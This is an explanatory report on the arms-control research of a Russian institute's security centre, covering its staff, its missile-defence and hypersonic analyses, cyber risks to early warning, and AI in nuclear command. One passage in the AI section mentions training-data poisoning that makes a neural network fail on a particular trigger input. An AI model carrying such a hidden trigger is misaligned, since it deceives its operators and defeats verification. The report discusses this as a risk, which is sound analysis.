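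Dmitry Stefanovich belongs to the department's Sector of Military Economy and Innovations. His degree from MEPhI, Moscow's nuclear engineering university, is in international relations, with a focus on scientific and technological cooperation. In 2019 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, in its programme on arms control and emerging technologies. He specialises in strategic weapons, long-range precision weapons and hypersonic missiles. One of his articles, from 2020, gives a Russian view of the spread of systems that link reconnaissance directly to strike weapons. PIR Center's *Alexey Arbatov celebrates his 75th birthday* (2026) confirms that he was a research fellow in the sector in January 2026.

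### What the mix of backgrounds makes possible

The Center's staff includes engineers, former negotiators and economists, and arms control proposals raise questions that no single profession can answer. Arbatov, for example, proposes putting hypersonic gliders under the same rules as ballistic missiles. An engineer can say whether the two are similar enough for that, a former negotiator knows what inspectors have been allowed to see in the past, and an economist can estimate how many gliders a country could afford.

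The Center's researchers also write together. Stefanovich has published with Bogdanov on the worldwide spread of missiles, with Romashkina on strategic risks and with Pankova on cooperation in space. These articles connect at least three of the Center's units. Dvorkin, a general, and Arbatov, a historian, wrote a book together that drew on Dvorkin's knowledge of the forces and Arbatov's knowledge of the talks.

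Work by former officials can also be hard to check. According to Strelets, many of the Fourth Institute's documents from Dvorkin's time are still secret. Dvorkin can draw on what he learned there, but he cannot publish the models behind it, so readers outside the government have to take part of his judgement on trust.

The staff's experience also gives the Center access to foreign experts at a time when official contacts are few. The Carnegie Endowment's undated profile *Vladimir Dvorkin* lists Dvorkin as chairman of the Luxembourg Forum's organising committee, on which Oznobishchev is a deputy chairman. Stefanovich has advised the United Nations' disarmament research institute on a tabletop exercise about hypersonic weapons. In 2022 and 2023, during the war in Ukraine, he belonged to a network of young professionals from the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the Institute for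 Security and Technology's *Dmitry Stefanovich*. He has also taken part in many unofficial dialogues, some of which include government officials. Such meetings cannot produce a treaty, but they let specialists on each side learn the other's concerns.

The age of its researchers is probably the Center's greatest weakness. Arbatov is 75 and Zagorsky 67, and Dvorkin is one of the few people still working who helped to prepare SALT II. Few researchers were recruited in the 1990s, so there are few in mid-career to take over. The 2017 conference was one attempt to deal with this, since its speakers were young researchers and postgraduates from IMEMO and other Academy institutes.

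Some younger researchers have left the Center. Natalia Shapiro, once a junior research fellow there, had moved to IMEMO's Peace and Conflict Research Group by September 2025, according to PIR Center's *Shapiro, Natalia I*. Petr Topychkanov left for SIPRI in Stockholm, though his present post and the dates of his time in Moscow are uncertain.

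## Research on strategic stability and new technologies

Much of the Center's work on new technologies appears in collective volumes that Arbatov edits. Its researchers judge a technology mainly by its effect on strategic stability, meaning whether it gives a nuclear power a reason to strike first. That often depends on who has the technology and what they use it to protect.

### The SIPRI supplement and its successor

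IMEMO publishes the SIPRI supplement in English as a separate book. Arbatov and Oznobishchev were chief editors of the 2020 and 2022 volumes, and the Swiss defence department supported both.

The 2020 volume has nine chapters of analysis and a survey of the year's official Russian documents on security. Arbatov wrote about extending New START, Anatoly Diakov about the trade in nuclear materials, and Bogdanov and Alexey Kupriyanov about deterrence between India and Pakistan. Other chapters cover NATO, the Arctic and the Middle East. The 2022 volume has seven chapters, beginning with one on the war in Ukraine. Arbatov wrote about a successor to New START, Diakov about controlling nuclear warheads, and Pavel Karasev about cyberwarfare.

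There is no sign of an English supplement after 2022. The project relied on a Swedish partner and Swiss funding, and the war probably made both harder to keep, so the project may well have ended.

Another annual, launched by IMEMO and MGIMO, has since taken over much of its role. The first issue, IMEMO's *Strategic Review 2023*, was published in 2024. A MGIMO development programme supports the series. The third issue, *Strategic Review 2025*, has eight chapters, each in Russian and English.

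Artificial intelligence is a small part of this output. Two of the 24 chapters of analysis in the two supplements and the 2025 review are about AI. IMEMO's summary of its *Стратегический обзор 2024* (2024) ("Strategic Review 2024") lists missile proliferation in Asia and nuclear technology in space among its subjects, but not AI.

### Missile defence

In the 2020 supplement, Karasev describes two opposing effects of missile defense. It can make a first strike more attractive, because an attacker who has already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles has to stop only the few that survive. A defense far too weak to stop a full attack might still be able to stop that retaliation. But defenses around a country's own missiles help them survive an attack, which makes a first strike against that country less useful.

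In *Strategic Review 2025*, Alexander Ermakov examines how many missiles the American missile defense system could stop. In 1996 the Clinton administration planned to build it in three stages. The first 20 interceptors were meant to stop five warheads without decoys, 100 to stop ten missiles with simple decoys, and 250 to stop twenty such missiles. The planners therefore expected to need ten or more interceptors for each missile with decoys. Ermakov estimates that the United States had close to 60 interceptors in Alaska by the summer of 2025, which at that rate would stop about six missiles with decoys. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the 700 missiles and bombers that New START allowed Russia, 35 would be left, many of them carrying several warheads.

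President Donald Trump wants a much larger shield, the Golden Dome. His January 2025 order called for protection against every adversary, including great powers, with interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised a fully working system by the end of his term.

Ermakov doubts that the system of orbiting interceptors will work as advertised. Satellites keep moving, so only a few are over any launch site at a given moment. Stopping several missiles fired together from one area would take thousands of satellites, which would need constant replacement as they fell out of orbit. Orbits tilted at about 45 degrees would suit intercepting Chinese or North Korean missiles but would cover only southern Russia, while polar orbits would spread the interceptors thinly over the whole Earth. Russia, and even China, could overwhelm the system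 by firing many missiles at once.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said that space interceptors are feasible, and Lockheed Martin hopes to test one in 2028. But a successful test would not address Ermakov's objection to the number of satellites and the cost of replacing them.

Ermakov also suggests that the American military may have the more modest aim of protecting its own missile silos and command centres. An attacker has to be sure of destroying each silo, so even an imperfect defence complicates an attack. Washington could then deter Russia and China at the same time without enlarging its arsenal by half or more, an increase that would set off an arms race. Such a shield would be good for strategic stability, but interceptors in orbit can also defend cities, and Russian planners will probably assume that they are meant to.

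Bogdanov and colleagues expect financial and technical problems to slow and shrink the Golden Dome, as happened to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. But they think it will still influence weapons programmes and arms control talks for years.

### Conventional and hypersonic weapons

Long-range conventional weapons could allow a country to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers and radar aircraft. The drones did not need to be fast because they were launched close to their targets. Russian officials said that several aircraft had caught fire and that all the damaged ones could be repaired. In their chapter of the 2025 review, Romashkina and Stefanovich treat this attack, and Israel's strikes on Iranian missile and nuclear sites that month, as evidence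 that remotely controlled weapons can threaten strategic forces.

The Ukrainian attack also shows the limits of the danger. Bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear forces to hit, and Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines and did not respond with nuclear weapons.

A country with a smaller arsenal might react differently. In the same volume, Alexander Nikitin reports the Pentagon's view that China's strategy includes considering a nuclear first strike if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. China says it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The Pentagon may be wrong, but American planners who accept its view must treat a conventional strike on Chinese missiles as a possible start to nuclear war.

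Romashkina and Stefanovich point out that hypersonic weapons, often described as dangerous because they are fast, are generally slower than traditional long-range ballistic missiles. These weapons reduce the time to respond because the defender probably detects them later and takes longer to work out where they are going. A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar for longer, and it can change course.

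In a 2022 article on missile proliferation, Bogdanov and Stefanovich also suggested that a hypersonic missile could, in theory, carry loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. This would matter most for mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving.

The chapter is less balanced about Russia's own weapons. It presents the Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glider, as a way to get through American defences. That is a good argument if Russia fires it in retaliation. But American officers who detect an Avangard late have the same problem as Russian officers who detect an American glider late, and the chapter does not discuss this.

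### Cyberattacks on command and warning systems

Romashkina, A. Markov and Stefanovich published a short book on strategic stability and information technology in 2020. IMEMO published another by them, *Information Technologies and International Security*, in 2023. Romashkina's concern about attacks on military infrastructure applies especially to early-warning systems, because an intruder could make them show a false attack or hide a real one.

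Karasev writes that intruders might enter military networks through commercial software, imported components, sites connected to public networks, or employees who are careless or have been recruited by an enemy. He argues that these networks are at least as likely as civilian ones to have weaknesses. His main evidence is an American government audit that reported critical flaws in almost all the major weapons programmes the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017.

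The audit supports his general point, but it covered many kinds of weapons programmes and doesn't establish that anyone could break into a nuclear command system. Suspicion alone can still do harm, because a government that thinks an enemy could blind its warning system in a crisis has a reason to act before that happens.

### Artificial intelligence

Karasev's chapter in the 2020 supplement, *Challenges and Threats of Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the technical weaknesses of neural networks. These networks learn from large sets of examples, and nobody can test them in every situation they might meet. Small changes to an image can make a network misread it completely. An enemy could also plant false data during training, so that the system works normally until it receives a particular input. Because operators often cannot see why a network reached a decision, they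 cannot verify that a weapon follows the laws of war.

Karasev described the AI of the time as able to do only narrow, strictly defined tasks. That description is out of date, since a single model can now do many kinds of work, but the problem of verification remains.

He was cautious in judging how AI would affect nuclear weapons, because no country had yet shown that it made nuclear command systems more effective. He expected better analysis of data from warning sensors to reduce the risk of launching by mistake, but thought better surveillance could also expose hidden weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting. He thought the worst danger was a command system with so much autonomy that a technical error could start a nuclear war.

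Karasev recommended that governments choose a safe degree of autonomy for each use, learn to identify and classify the errors that AI makes, and make a special study of its use in nuclear deterrence. He did not expect a multilateral treaty on autonomous weapons soon. China wanted a binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons, while Russia and the United States both considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Karasev thought the similar Russian and American views might lead to a bilateral agreement. This was optimistic, since the two countries mainly agreed that they needed no new rules. In 2026 Romashkina and Stefanovich still described official dialogue on the subject as slow.

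In their own chapter, they write that AI could help nuclear forces improve early warning, keep command systems working during a war, plan the routes of submarines and mobile missiles, select targets and organise supplies. They think the greatest threat is AI that helps an attacker use data from very large groups of satellites to find and track nuclear weapons in real time. The same methods could help a defender notice preparations for an attack and move its missiles out of danger. They conclude that AI could strengthen strategic stability if countries cooperate at least enough to understand how it affects one another's forces.

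The two chapters differ over autonomy in command systems. Romashkina and Stefanovich think AI could ensure that launch orders reach the forces under any conditions, which would discourage an enemy from trying to cut off the leadership. Karasev feared this kind of system. The positions are compatible if the machine only passes on a human order. Romashkina and Stefanovich note that Russian policy leaves the launch decision to the president, and they quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who called replacing humans in that decision "currently inappropriate", a phrase that leaves room for a change of policy.

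They also believe the Biden administration overlooked some possible consequences when it sought international support for human control over nuclear command. They do not name those consequences, so the criticism is hard to assess. China has supported the general principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Romashkina and Stefanovich's strongest evidence suggests that human control needs to be stricter. They discuss the Gospel, an Israeli system that uses AI to propose targets in Gaza. By the estimates they cite, it identifies 3,000 to 15,000 targets a month, or roughly 100 to 500 a day. The commander on duty makes the final decision on each strike, but they report doubts that people can properly analyse so many targets. Karasev had likewise argued that having a human in the decision chain would not be enough.

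In September 2026, Stefanovich told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that AI could also make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. In a fuller version from Sputnik's Chinese service, he cited reports by the American AI company Anthropic that non-state groups, and sometimes states, had used AI to develop weapons, missiles and drones. These reports only indirectly support a claim about nuclear weapons, which also require materials that are very hard to obtain.

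### The time to decide on launch on warning

Warning time matters most to a country that plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. The policy discourages a first strike, because the attacker may hit only empty silos, but it also means that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Neither AI chapter gives a timetable, but an invented example with round numbers shows how much time a president might have to decide. If an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launch crews need five minutes to receive an order and fire, the president must give the order by minute 25. Satellites detect the launch within two minutes, but radar doesn't confirm it until minute 15, which leaves ten minutes for a decision after confirmation.

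Now suppose the missile comes from much closer and takes 12 minutes. Radar confirms it at minute 6, and the crews still need five minutes, so the president must decide by minute 7, one minute after the confirmation.

| | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| If a suspected cyber intrusion adds 3 minutes of checks | 7 minutes | None |
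| If automated analysis confirms the attack 2 minutes sooner | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |

A president with no time to decide has to launch on unconfirmed data, authorize someone else in advance to launch, or accept losing the missiles on the ground. The first two make an accidental war more likely, and the third makes a first strike more attractive to the enemy. This is why Bogdanov and colleagues worry so much about intermediate-range missiles returning to Europe.

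Automation appears to help in both cases, and Karasev agrees that better analysis of sensor data could prevent mistakes. But a president who gains two minutes this way also relies more on a system whose reasoning nobody can check in the time available. The extra time helps only if the system is less likely to be wrong than the officers it replaces, and countries have no data from real nuclear attacks to test it on.

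The problem may soon involve a third large nuclear power, China. According to Nikitin, China is building hundreds of silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, and American officials believe it is also building an early-warning system based mainly on satellites. Its missile forces have already practised launching on warning. China used to keep almost all its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a hasty launch practically impossible.

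### Positions after New START

In *Стабильная стратегичность* ("Stable Strategicness"), a September 2026 article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, Stefanovich set out what he thinks should follow the treaty. He prefers the narrow meaning of strategic stability, which concerns only the first strike, to the broad one in some Russian defence ministry statements, which also covers terrorism and information warfare. The narrow meaning is more useful for arms control because negotiators can ask whether a particular weapon makes a first strike more attractive, whereas they could hardly ask that about terrorism.

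He also argues that lasting peace between countries requires legally binding limits on what each may do and with which weapons, and that knowing and respecting one another's real "red lines" is not enough. His view is close to Arbatov's and far from Trenin's. Red lines change during a crisis, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate them, whereas the parties to a treaty have agreed on the limits in advance.

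The obvious difficulty is finding a partner. Stefanovich himself thinks the present American government has no interest in discussing the newer Chinese versions of strategic stability, one of which Beijing has proposed as a basis for its relations with the United States. New limits also face serious opposition in Washington. Bogdanov and colleagues cite Eric Edelman and Franklin Miller, two former Pentagon officials, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 against renewing New START. On this view, the United States has to deter Russia and China together and therefore needs more nuclear weapons. The argument has some force, since New START did not limit China, but it would also justify a Russian build-up in reply.

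In November 2026 Stefanovich told the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva that nuclear weapons were becoming more important to national security. He pointed to American interest in nuclear weapons for regional war, which American experts defend as a way to stop escalation at each stage. Karaganov's case for a limited Russian strike rests on a similar assumption. If both governments adopted it, each would expect the other to stop escalating.

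Bogdanov and colleagues write that traditional arms control cannot work for AI, presumably because inspectors cannot count software as they do missiles. They propose that governments discuss the principles and limits of using AI in nuclear command. Romashkina and Stefanovich suggest starting with common definitions and an exchange of experience, including how each country thinks its rivals would react. They also mention other experts' proposals for better emergency communications and a formal promise to keep AI out of certain weapons. These measures are easier to agree on than a treaty, but a country could break a promise about AI in weapons without anyone noticing.

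Stefanovich sees little prospect of three-way talks on strategic weapons between the United States, Russia and China. In remarks that the state broadcaster RT carried on 16 November 2026, he said that neither Russia nor China was interested in the format. China considers it premature while the American and Russian arsenals remain so much larger than its own, and Russia is more interested in involving the other nuclear powers, by which he probably meant Britain and France. Warhead estimates support the Chinese objection for now. Nikitin puts the American arsenal at 5,177 warheads and reports a Pentagon estimate that China passed 600 in mid-2024. The objection will weaken if China reaches about 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon expects.

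The Kremlin had just confirmed that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping would meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. An article in the American magazine *The National Interest*, which appeared in Russian translation two days before the meeting, urged the three leaders to discuss how to keep AI from starting a nuclear war. Stefanovich's reasons for doubting three-way talks apply less to talks about AI. Unequal arsenals make it hard to agree on how many missiles each country may keep, but the three governments could still promise that a human will decide whether to fire them.
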